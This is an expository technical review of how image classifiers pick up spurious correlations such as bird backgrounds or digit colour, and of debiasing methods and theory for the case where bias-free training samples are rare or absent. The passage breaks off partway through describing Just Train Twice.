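# Debiasing a classifier without bias labels when bias-free training samples are few or absent

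## What it means to debias a classifier, and what bias-free samples are for

An image classifier learns from labelled examples to sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. It can learn to rely on a feature that has nothing to do with the class but usually accompanies it in the training images, and it then fails on images where the two don't occur together. The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset in which the classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting each one onto a new background of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and puffins, appear on water, and 95% of the landbirds appear on land. The remaining 5% of each appear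 on the opposite background.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a widely used image network, in the ordinary way. It classified 97.3% of test pictures correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) chose settings that gave better accuracy on the worst combination and reported results for all four: 99.3% for landbirds on land, 96.3% for waterbirds on water, 73.3% for landbirds on water and 72.6% for waterbirds on land. For both kinds of bird, changing only the background lowered accuracy by about 25 points.

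A classifier that used only the background, labeling every bird against water a waterbird and every bird against land a landbird, would be right for 95% of pictures mixed in the training proportions but wrong for every picture in the two rare combinations. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ordinary training after one pass through the data, their network came close to that rule, with an accuracy of 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst combination.

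### The terms

In Waterbirds, the background is the *bias attribute*, a feature that predicts the class in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. The bird itself, including its beak and wings, is the *core feature*, which defines the class and should determine the prediction. A sample is *bias-aligned* if it has the bias attribute usual for its class, as with a gull over the sea, and *bias-free* if it doesn't, as with a gull in a bamboo forest. The term "bias-free" can mislead, because the image still has a background, just not the usual one for that class. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Jung, Shim and colleagues, 2023) uses "bias-free", while many other papers use "bias-conflicting".

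The *bias-free ratio* is the share of training samples that are bias-free. It is 5% in Waterbirds, and experiments often use lower ratios of 2%, 1% and 0.5%. At a ratio of 0%, called *complete correlation*, the bias attribute predicts the class perfectly throughout the training set. Some papers report the share of biased samples instead, so "99.5%" in one table and "0.5%" in another can describe the same data. A *group* is all the samples that share one class and one value of the bias attribute, so Waterbirds has four groups.

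*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) defines this more formally. Here $y$ is the class, $b$ is the bias attribute, and the conditional entropy $H(y \mid b)$ is the uncertainty about $y$ that remains once $b$ is known. A dataset is biased when $H(y \mid b) \approx 0$ and a classifier could follow a rule based on $b$ instead of the intended one. A sample is bias-aligned if the rule based on $b$ classifies it correctly and bias-free if it does not.

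Such a correlation harms a classifier only when the bias attribute is easier to learn than the core feature. Nam and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that 99% of the images of each digit had that digit's own colour. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on test images whose colours no longer matched the digits, against 96.4% for a network trained on images without the correlation. When the task was instead to name the colour, with the digit as the misleading attribute, the scores were 99.97% and 100%. The correlation made almost no difference in this second task because colour is easier to learn than shape.

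*Debiasing* a classifier means training it to predict from the core feature even though the data also allow this easier route. *Plain training*, the baseline, minimises the average loss (the penalty for wrong or unsure answers) without trying to debias. In papers it appears as "vanilla" or ERM, for empirical risk minimisation.

Bias-free samples matter because they are the only training samples on which classifying by the bird and classifying by the background give different answers. For a picture of a gull over the sea, both rules give the same answer, and the loss is equally low. About 240 of the 4,795 training pictures in Waterbirds are bias-free, and only 56 of those show waterbirds on land. A classifier that used only the background would get the 240 bias-free pictures wrong and the rest right, so its average loss over the whole set would still be low.

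*Reweighting* increases the penalty by giving chosen samples more weight in the loss or by drawing them more often. If each of the 240 bias-free pictures counts 19 times, together they weigh about as much as the 4,555 bias-aligned pictures, and the background rule is wrong about half the time. Because this requires knowing which pictures to choose, many methods first train a *biased model*, an auxiliary network that relies on the bias attribute, and treat the samples it misclassifies as likely to be bias-free. If there are no bias-free samples, there is nothing to reweight, and the training data alone are not enough to determine whether the label refers to the bird or the background.

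Having some bias-free samples is not enough. The ResNet50 that scored 60.0% on the worst group had classified all its training pictures correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It had presumably memorized those 56 without learning much from them about waterbirds in general.

### Why nobody has labelled the bias

A *bias label* states which value of the bias attribute a sample has, such as "water" or "land" for a bird picture. Debiasing is much easier when every training image has one. Sagawa and colleagues used these labels to minimise the loss on whichever group was doing worst, a method called group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation). In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, group DRO reaches 91.4% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 72.6% for plain training.

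Bias labels are often missing in practice, and the most obvious reason is cost. To build a set of 2,595 photographs of actions in typical and untypical places, such as climbing on a rock wall or somewhere else, Nam and colleagues hired workers to answer up to three yes-or-no questions about a picture and draw a box around the part that revealed the location. Liu and colleagues give the example of a filter for toxic comments, for which someone would have to mark every demographic identity mentioned in each comment. In *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) add that privacy concerns may rule out labeling attributes such as ethnicity, and that annotators can be biased themselves.

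Even with money for labels, somebody has to suspect an attribute before anyone can label it. Nam and colleagues cite the finding that networks trained on ImageNet, a large general photo collection, rely more on texture than on shape. To discover this, researchers had to synthesise images with altered textures. Few people with a new dataset will run that kind of investigation for every attribute that might matter.

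Many methods presented as needing no bias labels still use them to choose settings. Practitioners usually choose a method's settings on a validation set, a batch of images held back from training. Just Train Twice, the method of Liu and colleagues, trains one network briefly, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Liu and colleagues choose the length of the first training run and the amount of extra weight by accuracy on the worst-performing validation group, which, as they acknowledge, requires bias labels for the validation images. Tsirigotis and colleagues' tables show separately whether each method uses bias labels in training and in validation. Group DRO uses them in both, Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice use them only in validation, and the method that Tsirigotis and colleagues propose uses them in neither.

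The Waterbirds validation set holds 1,199 images, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023), and Sagawa and colleagues spread each kind of bird evenly over the two backgrounds in it. Around 600 of those images are therefore bias-free, more than twice as many as in the training set. They wanted a stable comparison between methods, and they warn that a validation set split off at random would be as skewed as the training data. In *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that the papers for three well-known methods do not specify how the settings were chosen. The choice matters because several of these methods lose most of their advantage when tuned without bias labels.

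### The benchmark datasets

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of datasets, in which researchers either planted the correlation or found it already there.

| Dataset | Classes | Bias attribute | Training images | Bias-free samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 10 digits | colour of the digit | 60,000 | digits in another digit's colour |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 10 kinds of object | type of image damage, such as snow, fog or pixelation | 50,000 | objects with another class's damage |
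| BFFHQ | young, old | gender | about 18,000 | young men, old women |
| Waterbirds | waterbird, landbird | background | 4,795 | waterbirds on land, landbirds on water |
| CelebA | blond, not blond | gender | 162,770 | chiefly blond men |

In Dogs and Cats, another two-class dataset, bright fur is associated with one species and dark fur with the other. The bias-free samples are the animals with the opposite fur colour.

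The two ten-class sets are synthetic. For Colored MNIST, Nam and colleagues drew ten colours at random and assigned one to each digit, adding a little noise to vary the shade. A bias-free digit takes its colour from one of the other nine. Corrupted CIFAR-10 works in the same way with ten types of damage, and has two versions that use different lists of types. The experimenter controls the pairing and can therefore choose any bias-free ratio.

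BFFHQ consists of real portraits selected so that young faces are nearly all female and old faces nearly all male. In the training sets that Lee and colleagues use, a ratio of 0.5% means only 230 bias-free images for Colored MNIST, 90 for BFFHQ and 24 for Waterbirds. At 5%, the counts are 2,250, 900 and 240.

CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, fits the scheme less neatly because nobody designed its correlation between hair color and gender. Only 1,387 of its training images, under 1%, show blond men, and in the test by Liu and colleagues, a network with plain training classifies 47.2% of blond men correctly. Women without blond hair, the other mismatched group, are plentiful, and the same network classifies 95.1% of them correctly. The correlation thus runs mostly one way, since most blond people in the dataset are women but many women are not blond.

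Papers also use the name Waterbirds for different set-ups. Lee and colleagues use a new split with 8,654 test images instead of the original 5,794, and they start from an untrained network, whereas Sagawa and colleagues started from a pretrained one, so scores from the two set-ups are not comparable. *AIM* (2025) uses both "Waterbirds-95%" and "Waterbirds-100%", where the percentage is the share of bias-aligned samples, so class and bias are completely correlated in the second. Some class labels are also wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) points out that three species labelled as waterbirds are landbirds. With groups this small, differences of a point or two between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

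Jung and colleagues create completely correlated data by deleting the bias-free samples from the 0.5% version of a dataset. In a BFFHQ training set of 18,000 portraits, that would mean removing 90. Everything else stays the same, so comparing 0.5% with 0% comes close to isolating what those few samples contribute.

### Accuracy, and what guessing would score

Ordinary average accuracy hides the problem, because nearly all the weight falls on bias-aligned samples. Two other measures are common. Let there be $K$ classes and $L$ values of the bias attribute, and let $\mathrm{Acc}(y,b)$ be the accuracy on the group with class $y$ and attribute $b$. Then

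$$\text{group-balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{KL}\sum_{y,b}\mathrm{Acc}(y,b), \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{y,b}\,\mathrm{Acc}(y,b).$$

The four Waterbirds figures from Liu and colleagues give a group-balanced accuracy of 85.4% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.6%. The same network's average accuracy is 97.3% under the convention of Sagawa and colleagues, who weight each group by its share of the training set even though the test set has balanced backgrounds.

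Many papers that vary the bias-free ratio report accuracy on an "unbiased" test set, which has the same number of images in every group, so the result is group-balanced accuracy. Others report accuracy on the bias-free test images alone. When Lee and colleagues trained a plain network on BFFHQ at a bias-free ratio of 0.5%, it scored 73.5% on the full balanced test set but only 48.8% on the bias-free half.

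Such numbers mean little unless we know what a useless classifier would score. Two useful comparisons are a classifier that guesses at random and one that follows only the bias attribute. The figures below assume that each class has exactly one usual value of the bias attribute.

| Measure | Two classes: guessing | Two classes: following the bias | Ten classes: guessing | Ten classes: following the bias |
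|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-balanced accuracy | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Bias-free samples only | 50% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 50% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

Group-balanced accuracy does not distinguish a classifier that follows the bias from one that guesses at random. With ten digits and ten colours there are 100 groups, and a classifier that goes by colour gets ten of them entirely right and ninety entirely wrong, so it scores 10%, the same as guessing. On bias-free samples alone, it scores 0%, while guessing still scores 10%. In a two-class test on bias-free samples, guessing scores 50%, so a lower score means that the classifier still follows the bias.

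For BFFHQ, Jung and colleagues report accuracy only on bias-free faces, and it is 37.9% after plain training with no bias-free samples. Because there are only two classes, every wrong answer on these faces is the age class associated with the person's gender in the training data. The network gave that answer for 62% of them. A method that raised accuracy to 49% would have weakened the bias without showing that the classifier can judge age in these faces better than chance.

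The same experiments show how much a few bias-free samples help. When 0.5% of the training samples were bias-free, plain training scored 52.4% on BFFHQ and 39.1% on Colored MNIST. Without those samples, the scores fell to 37.9% on BFFHQ and 12.5% on Colored MNIST, barely above the 10% that a classifier using only colour would score. Removing the samples shrank the training sets by only 0.5%, so having less data can hardly explain the drop.

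### A running example in round numbers

An example training set has 10,000 images in ten classes of 1,000 each. Colour is the bias attribute, and each class has its own usual colour. Depending on the version, 500, 100, 50 or 0 images are bias-free, split equally among the classes, and each has a colour chosen at random from the other nine. The ten classes and ten colours form 100 groups, of which ten are bias-aligned and ninety are bias-free.

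| Bias-free ratio | Bias-free images | Per class | Bias-free groups with no image (of 90, expected) | Weight per bias-free image to equal the aligned total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 50 | fewer than 1 | 19 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | about 28 | 99 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 5 | about 50 | 199 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 90 | no weight is enough |

A shortage of bias-free samples causes problems well before their ratio reaches zero. At 5%, nearly every combination of class and colour occurs in the training set. At 0.5%, more than half of the bias-free combinations are missing, though a group-balanced test will score the classifier on all of them. Each class also has only five images from which the classifier can learn that colour is irrelevant.

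## What the training data can and cannot decide when bias-free samples are few or absent

How much the training data can settle depends on which combinations of class and bias attribute occur in them. There are three situations. With *rare combinations*, every group has some training images, as in Waterbirds, where 56 waterbirds appear on land. With *missing combinations*, some groups are empty but the bias attribute still doesn't determine the class. This would happen if those 56 images were deleted from Waterbirds, because either kind of bird could still appear on water. With *complete correlation*, the bias attribute determines the class, as it would if the landbirds on water were deleted too. In the notation of Nam and colleagues, $H(y \mid b)$ is above zero in the first two situations and zero in the third.

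A practitioner can't tell which situation applies from the bias-free ratio alone. At a ratio of 0.5%, BFFHQ has 90 bias-free portraits across only two bias-free groups. At the same ratio, more than half of the 90 bias-free groups in the running example are empty.

### Why complete correlation leaves the label ambiguous

Suppose every training image shows either a red 0 labelled 0 or a green 1 labelled 1. Classifying by either shape or colour gives zero training loss. Whoever labelled the images may have been recording the digit, with colour happening to match it, or recording the colour, with the digit happening to match. The core feature and the bias attribute swap roles between these two cases, but the training set is identical.

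A learning algorithm that sees only this training set must return the same classifier in both worlds (or, if it involves chance, the same distribution of classifiers). Show that classifier a green zero. The right answer is 0 in the shape world and 1 in the colour world, and since there are only two classes, whatever the classifier answers is right in exactly one of them. If its accuracy on bias-free images is $a$ in the shape world, it is $1-a$ in the colour world, and the average over the two is

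$$\tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Neither more training images of the same kind nor a larger network would change this. With more than two classes, a prediction can be wrong under both meanings of the labels, so the average accuracy over the two is at most 50%. In BFFHQ, the plainly trained network classifies 37.9% of bias-free faces correctly. The same predictions would be 62.1% correct if the labels had meant gender instead of age.

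A practitioner usually knows that the label means the digit, but that knowledge is not in the images or the labels, so the algorithm can't use it unless someone supplies it. Good results are still possible at a bias-free ratio of 0%, but any method that achieves them must have used information from outside the training set, perhaps only a preference built into the network. The same information would mislead the method if the label meant the bias attribute instead.

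Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, put the point generally. For a data distribution $p$ and a set $\mathcal{F}$ of possible classifiers, they define the *ε-optimal set* as all classifiers whose expected loss $\mathcal{L}_p$ on that distribution is at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} \mid \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon \}.$$

When $\varepsilon$ is small, any two members give nearly the same predictions on data from $p$, so neither the training images nor a validation set from the same distribution can show which one will do better on data from a different distribution.

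If the loss counts errors, the rule that follows the bias has an expected loss equal to the bias-free ratio. At a ratio of 5%, this rule leaves the set when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.05. At 0.5%, $\varepsilon$ has to be below 0.005 to exclude it, and a random validation set of 1,000 images would contain about five on which the rule fails. At 0%, the rule stays in the set even for $\varepsilon = 0$.

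Lee, Yao and Finn tested standard methods on images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph. In training, zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, and the classifier was meant to rely on the photograph. On a test set with all four combinations, plain training, Just Train Twice and group DRO did no better than 50%, the score for following the digit alone. Group DRO failed even with bias labels because two of the four groups had no training images to weight.

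### Which feature a network picks by default

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, measured which features a network relies on when several fit the training labels equally well. They built training sets in which every feature studied predicts the label perfectly, so the data are the same whichever feature is intended. One set had simple drawn objects whose colour, scale, shape and orientation changed together across three classes. Another had photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age changed together across two classes. They then tested the trained networks on a balanced set, labelled by each feature in turn. A classifier that follows one feature completely scores 100% under that feature's labels and only chance level under any other's.

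Scimeca and colleagues trained a feedforward network, a ResNet and a vision transformer, each from ten random starting points. On the drawn objects, all three relied almost completely on colour. The feedforward network and the transformer scored 33.3%, the chance level, on every other feature, while the ResNet also picked up some scale, then shape, then orientation. The preference was weaker on faces, but every architecture relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. When the researchers left out the feature the models relied on most, the models relied on the next one instead.

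They attribute this to simplicity. The smallest ResNet they found that could fit the labels for each feature needed about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for scale, 17,600 for shape and more than 273,000 for orientation. Far more settings of a network's weights compute simple functions than complicated ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple one. They also took networks that already followed shape, scale or orientation, disturbed the weights and trained them again. With larger disturbances, the networks drifted towards colour.

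The complexity estimates cover four features of one synthetic dataset and use parameter counts as a proxy. On the face images, none of the three labelled features explained the networks' perfect accuracy on images like those in training, so the networks were probably also using an unlabelled feature. Still, the agreement across architectures makes it unlikely that changing the architecture alone will fix the problem. When several features predict the training labels equally well, a network favours some of them for reasons unrelated to what the labels mean.

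### What can break the tie in the right direction

Methods for complete correlation draw on five kinds of outside information. Each helps only if something further is true.

| Information | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The bias attribute is easier to learn than the core feature | A network trained to take the easy route learns the bias and little of the core feature |
| The type of bias, such as colour or texture, is known | The class is still recognisable once everything of that type is gone |
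| A pretrained model, possibly with the names of the classes | Pretraining has separated the two features, and the names describe the core feature |
| Unlabelled images in which the correlation fails | Such images exist, in proportions that suit the method |
| A few new labels | Someone can find bias-free images and label them by the core feature |

Editing images to create the missing combinations needs one of these too, because the editor has to know which feature to change.

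Knowing the type of bias does not guarantee that a method designed to remove it will help. Nam and colleagues tested HEX, a method designed to remove texture, on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where the bias is a form of texture. At a bias-free ratio of 5%, HEX scored 21.7% and plain training scored 45.2%. HEX presumably removed a lot of information that the classifier needed to recognise the objects.

How well unlabelled images help can depend on how often the bias rule is right on them, which is hard to check. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, studied methods that train several classifiers to agree on the training data but disagree on unlabelled images. One method worked best when the bias rule was right on half of the unlabelled images, and another when it was wrong on all of them. At other proportions, accuracy dropped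 by up to 30 points, and both methods fell to chance as the correlation in the unlabelled images became nearly complete. Even when such a method works, it produces several candidate classifiers, and someone has to choose between them. If the training images show cows on grass and camels on sand, one labelled picture of a cow in the desert could be enough to make that choice.

Metadata, such as the time or place of a photograph, might seem to belong in the table. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, worked out when it suffices. Their method uses metadata $Z$ to split the training set into environments and looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. The main theorem covers a classifier that selects from separately observed features. It assumes that the classifier is flexible enough to fit the label from any selection, that each feature carries some information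 about the label that the others lack, and that adding features doesn't hide the instability of a bias attribute. The metadata then have to meet two conditions. For the core features $X_v$, no split $\rho(Z)$ may change how well they predict the label $Y$. For each bias attribute $X_s$, at least one split must change it:

$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v), \qquad H(Y \mid X_s) - H(Y \mid X_s, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0.$$

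Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient and, under similar assumptions, necessary for their method. The theorem establishes which features the method selects but gives no rate, so a practitioner can't use it to work out how many samples are enough. It can't apply when the correlation is complete, because $H(Y \mid X_s)$ is already zero and no split can lower it, so the second condition fails whatever the metadata are.

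### When the core feature is the easier one

Most methods without bias labels rely on the first row of the table. There is good evidence that a bias does harm only when it is easy to learn. Nam and colleagues found the same asymmetry in Corrupted CIFAR-10 as in Colored MNIST, at a bias-free ratio of 1%. The correlation cut accuracy at naming the object from 80.0% to 22.7%, but accuracy at naming the corruption only from 99.6% to 98.3%. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) makes this an explicit premise, the "strong spurious assumption", under which a model becomes biased only when the bias attribute is the stronger feature.

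Plain training already works wherever the assumption is false, but the assumption could still do harm, because a practitioner without bias labels doesn't know which case applies and may run the debiasing method anyway. Lin and colleagues tested what happens then on two versions of a two-class Colored MNIST, one with shape as the core feature and colour as the bias, and the other with the roles swapped. In both versions, shape agreed with the label in 75% of training images and colour in 85%, independently of each other. On the test images, the bias attribute agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

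| Method | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, colour is core |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL, which infers environments from a biased model | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, which is given the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Training on the core feature alone | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL relies on shape in both columns. This works well in the first, where shape is the core feature, but in the second, where colour is the core feature, it turns a working classifier into one far worse than guessing. Learning from Failure loses six points in the second column. IRM does well in both because the environments it is given show which relation is stable.

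A feature can also be easier to learn from some samples in a dataset than from others. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), even a small number of samples with a simple bias attribute and a complex core feature can make a model rely mainly on the bias. A practitioner who checks only whether the core feature is easy to learn from typical images could therefore miss the problem.

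In this experiment, shape and colour indicated different classes in about a third of the training images, but the data still didn't determine which was the core feature, because neither always matched the label. Lin and colleagues prove this more generally. For any distribution pooled from several environments in which a bias attribute occurs together with the label, another process generates the same distribution but has part of that attribute among its core features. The theorem concerns the full distribution, so more data would not help.

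Benchmarks such as Waterbirds avoid this difficulty only because people assume that the core feature, the type of bird, fits essentially every label. Under that assumption, a gull labeled "waterbird" in a bamboo forest is an exception to the rule that the background determines the label, but fits the rule that the bird does. The same pictures are also consistent with labels that record the background and are wrong 5% of the time.

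### When some combinations are missing

With missing combinations, the training data can contain enough information to work out the empty groups, given an assumption about how class and bias attribute combine. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, assume that each makes its own separate contribution to the image. For an image $x$ with class $y$ and bias attribute $b$,

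$$p(x \mid y, b) = \frac{1}{Z(y,b)} \exp\big(-E_1(x,y) - E_2(x,b)\big),$$

where $E_1$ depends only on the class, $E_2$ only on the attribute, and $Z(y,b)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. They also assume that the training images have bias labels. If a learned model of this form matches the true distribution on every group in the training set, it also matches on every group in what they call the *discrete affine hull* of those groups. The hull contains the groups that one can write as a sum of seen groups with positive or negative weights adding up to 1. In Waterbirds without waterbirds on land, the missing group is

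$$(\text{waterbird, land}) = (\text{landbird, land}) - (\text{landbird, water}) + (\text{waterbird, water}).$$

Subtracting the landbirds on water from the landbirds on land isolates the change of background, and adding that change to the waterbirds on water gives waterbirds on land. This cannot be done with only the two bias-aligned groups, landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, because bird and background always change together. Mahajan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, nothing outside the hull can be recovered, which agrees with the role-swapping argument.

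In the running example, adding nine well-placed bias-free combinations to the ten bias-aligned ones is enough to bring all 100 groups into the hull. The 50 bias-free images at a ratio of 0.5% almost certainly include such a set. But the theorem assumes that the learner has matched the distribution of every seen group exactly, and five images per class are far too few for that.

The usual debiasing methods don't exploit this structure. Tsirigotis and colleagues trained networks to classify the shape of a coloured object held by a robot arm, with each shape shown in only some of the six colours. With two colours per shape, the training set covered 33.3% of the combinations in the balanced test set. Plain training scored 31.9%, group DRO 31.2% and Just Train Twice 31.9%, so none beat the 33.3% that a network would score by getting every seen combination right and every unseen one wrong. Their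 own method, which starts from features learned without class labels, reached 59.6%, and they attribute the gain to that pretraining.

### When every combination occurs but some are rare

Once every group has at least a few images, the limits concern how well a classifier can learn from so few. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, derive a limit that holds for every algorithm. Their setting has two classes and a single input between 0 and 1. There are $n_{\mathrm{maj}}$ training samples from a majority group and $n_{\min}$ from a minority group, the test data contain both equally, and the learner knows which group each training sample came from. The probability of a label given the input is the same in both groups and changes gradually (it is 1-Lipschitz). Let $\tau$ be the overlap between the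 two groups' inputs, from 0 for none to 1 for identical distributions. Then for any algorithm there is a problem of this kind on which its expected error exceeds the best achievable error by at least

$$\frac{1}{200\,\big(n_{\min}(2-\tau) + n_{\mathrm{maj}}\,\tau\big)^{1/3}}.$$

If the majority group is the bias-aligned images and the minority group is the bias-free ones, no image belongs to both, so the overlap is zero and $n_{\mathrm{maj}}$ drops out of the bound. Extra bias-aligned images therefore don't improve it. Chatterji and colleagues also prove that a simple method comes within a constant factor of $n_{\min}^{-1/3}$. The method discards majority samples until the groups are equal in size (undersampling), divides the input range into intervals and predicts the most common label in each. They obtain the same rate when the minority is a rare class, with a lower bound of $\tfrac{1}{600}\,n_{\min}^{-1/3}$.

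At this rate, going from 500 bias-free images to 50 roughly doubles the unavoidable excess error, and halving that error takes eight times as many images. The bound is informative about this trend but not about the size of the error, since for 50 images it guarantees only that the excess error is at least about 0.1 percentage points.

Chatterji and colleagues found the same dependence on the minority when one class was rare. They started with 2,500 cat pictures and 500 dog pictures. Adding dogs raised balanced test accuracy by about 6 points, while adding cats raised it little or not at all and sometimes lowered it. They also collected published results in which undersampling with known groups reached 89.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, against 87.6% for the best alternative. On MultiNLI, a text dataset, undersampling trailed the best method by 9 points, so discarding data can lower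 accuracy.

The limit applies to a learner that assumes only that labels change gradually with the input. A learner that already represents a gull's beak the same way on water and on land can also learn about beaks from bias-aligned pictures. Outside information is therefore valuable well before the number of bias-free samples reaches zero.

Training can also fail to use bias-free samples that would be sufficient in principle. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a small network whose inputs are $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$. The class depends on the core feature, which is whether the first two numbers differ, so neither number alone predicts the class. The third number is the bias attribute, and it predicts the class by itself except in a share $\lambda$ of samples, the bias-free ratio. They prove that if $\lambda$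 shrinks faster than $1/\log d$, then under certain limits on network width, learning rate, batch size and starting weights, accuracy tends to 100% on bias-aligned samples and to 0% on bias-free ones as $d$ grows. This happens even with about as many samples as the network would need to learn the core feature if the bias attribute were absent.

The network learns the bias attribute first because that attribute is useful on its own for predicting the label. Once the network classifies the bias-aligned samples confidently, their loss is close to zero and they barely change the weights. The network then learns the core feature extremely slowly, and there are too few bias-free samples to compensate.

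For a fixed $\lambda$, simulations by LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that the network can eventually learn the core feature, though it keeps the bias attribute as well. In a simplified model of one neuron, they find that the core feature grows at the rate

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

This gives 0.28 at a bias-free ratio of 5% and 0.053 at 0.5%, so the core feature needs more than five times as long to overtake the bias attribute. The rate approaches zero as the ratio does. The network in this analysis trains on new samples at every step, so it cannot memorise them. A network that trains repeatedly on the same 50 bias-free images can also lower its loss by memorising them.

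## Finding the few bias-free samples and giving them more weight

Without bias labels, the main clue that a sample is bias-free is that a network gets it wrong early in training. Nam and colleagues saw this in training curves for Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10. The loss on bias-free images rose at first and began to fall only after the loss on bias-aligned images had quickly dropped to almost zero. When the misleading attribute was harder to learn than the target attribute, the two curves were almost indistinguishable.

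### Learning from Failure, step by step

Learning from Failure (LfF) trains two networks side by side on the same batches. One is the biased model, and the other is the classifier that the practitioner keeps.

The biased model trains with a loss that favours images it already classifies confidently. Let $p$ be the probability that a network gives to the correct label. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy (CE), is $-\log p$. LfF replaces it with generalised cross-entropy (GCE):

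$$\mathrm{GCE}(p) = \frac{1-p^q}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1.$$

As $q$ approaches zero, this turns into ordinary cross-entropy. The difference is easiest to see in the gradient, which determines how strongly an image changes the network's weights $\theta$:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{GCE}}{\partial\theta} = p^q\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial\theta}.$$

Nam and colleagues set $q$ to 0.7. At the start of training on ten classes, $p$ is about 0.1 for every image, so the factor $p^q$ is about 0.2. As the network starts to rely on colour, $p$ rises for bias-aligned images and falls for bias-free ones. A bias-free image with $p = 0.01$ has a factor of 0.04, which gives it one twenty-fifth of the influence it would have under ordinary cross-entropy. For a bias-aligned image with $p = 0.99$, the factor is 0.99. Bias-free images therefore do little to correct the network's reliance on colour, and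 the gap between the two groups grows as training continues.

The second network trains with ordinary cross-entropy, but each image's loss has a weight that compares the two networks:

$$W(x) = \frac{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x),y)}{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x),y)+\mathrm{CE}(f_D(x),y)},$$

where $f_B$ is the biased model and $f_D$ the second network. The weight is close to 1 when the biased model does much worse than the second network on that image, and close to 0 when it does much better. The table works this out for made-up but plausible probabilities, in a dataset where zeros are usually red.

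| Image | $p$, biased model | $p$, second network | CE, biased model | CE, second network | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 0 (bias-aligned) | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.010 | 0.511 | 0.02 |
| Green 0 (bias-free) | 0.01 | 0.30 | 4.605 | 1.204 | 0.79 |
| Green 0 that the biased model has memorised | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.105 | 1.204 | 0.08 |

The green 0 has about 41 times the weight of the red one. Whether that is enough depends on how many images of each kind there are. In the running example at a bias-free ratio of 5%, the weights add up to about 396 for the 500 bias-free images and 183 for the 9,500 bias-aligned ones. At 0.5%, the totals are about 40 and 192, so the bias-free images have only about a sixth of the total weight.

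The last row shows the method's weakness. If the biased model memorises the green 0, the image's weight falls by a factor of ten, almost to that of a bias-aligned image.

The weights also change during training. When the second network also reaches 0.99 on the red 0, that image's weight rises to 0.5, but by then its loss is too small for the higher weight to have much effect. Because single loss values are noisy, LfF computes the weight from a running average of the losses.

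On Colored MNIST with 1% bias-free training samples, LfF scored 74.0%, compared with 50.3% for plain training and 71.3% for group DRO, which used bias labels. On CelebA, LfF raised accuracy on the mismatched groups from 52.5% to 81.2%, close to group DRO's 83.4%.

Most of LfF's gain depends on how strongly the biased model follows the bias. When Nam and colleagues trained the biased model with ordinary cross-entropy instead of the generalised loss, LfF scored 49.9% on Colored MNIST, no better than plain training. A network trained with the ordinary loss gets about half of the bias-free digits right, so it has partly learned shape, and its errors miss many of the bias-free samples. With the generalised loss, the biased model stayed near random guessing on those digits. The gain also depends on how the biased model is used. A rule from an earlier method, RUBi, masks the second network's predictions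 instead of weighting the samples, and it scored 52.4% in the same test.

### Just Train Twice

In Just Train Twice, by Liu and colleagues, the two networks train one after the other, both with ordinary cross-entropy. If $E$ is the set of training images that the first network misclassifies after its short run, the second network minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\lambda\,\ell(x,y) + \sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(x,y),$$

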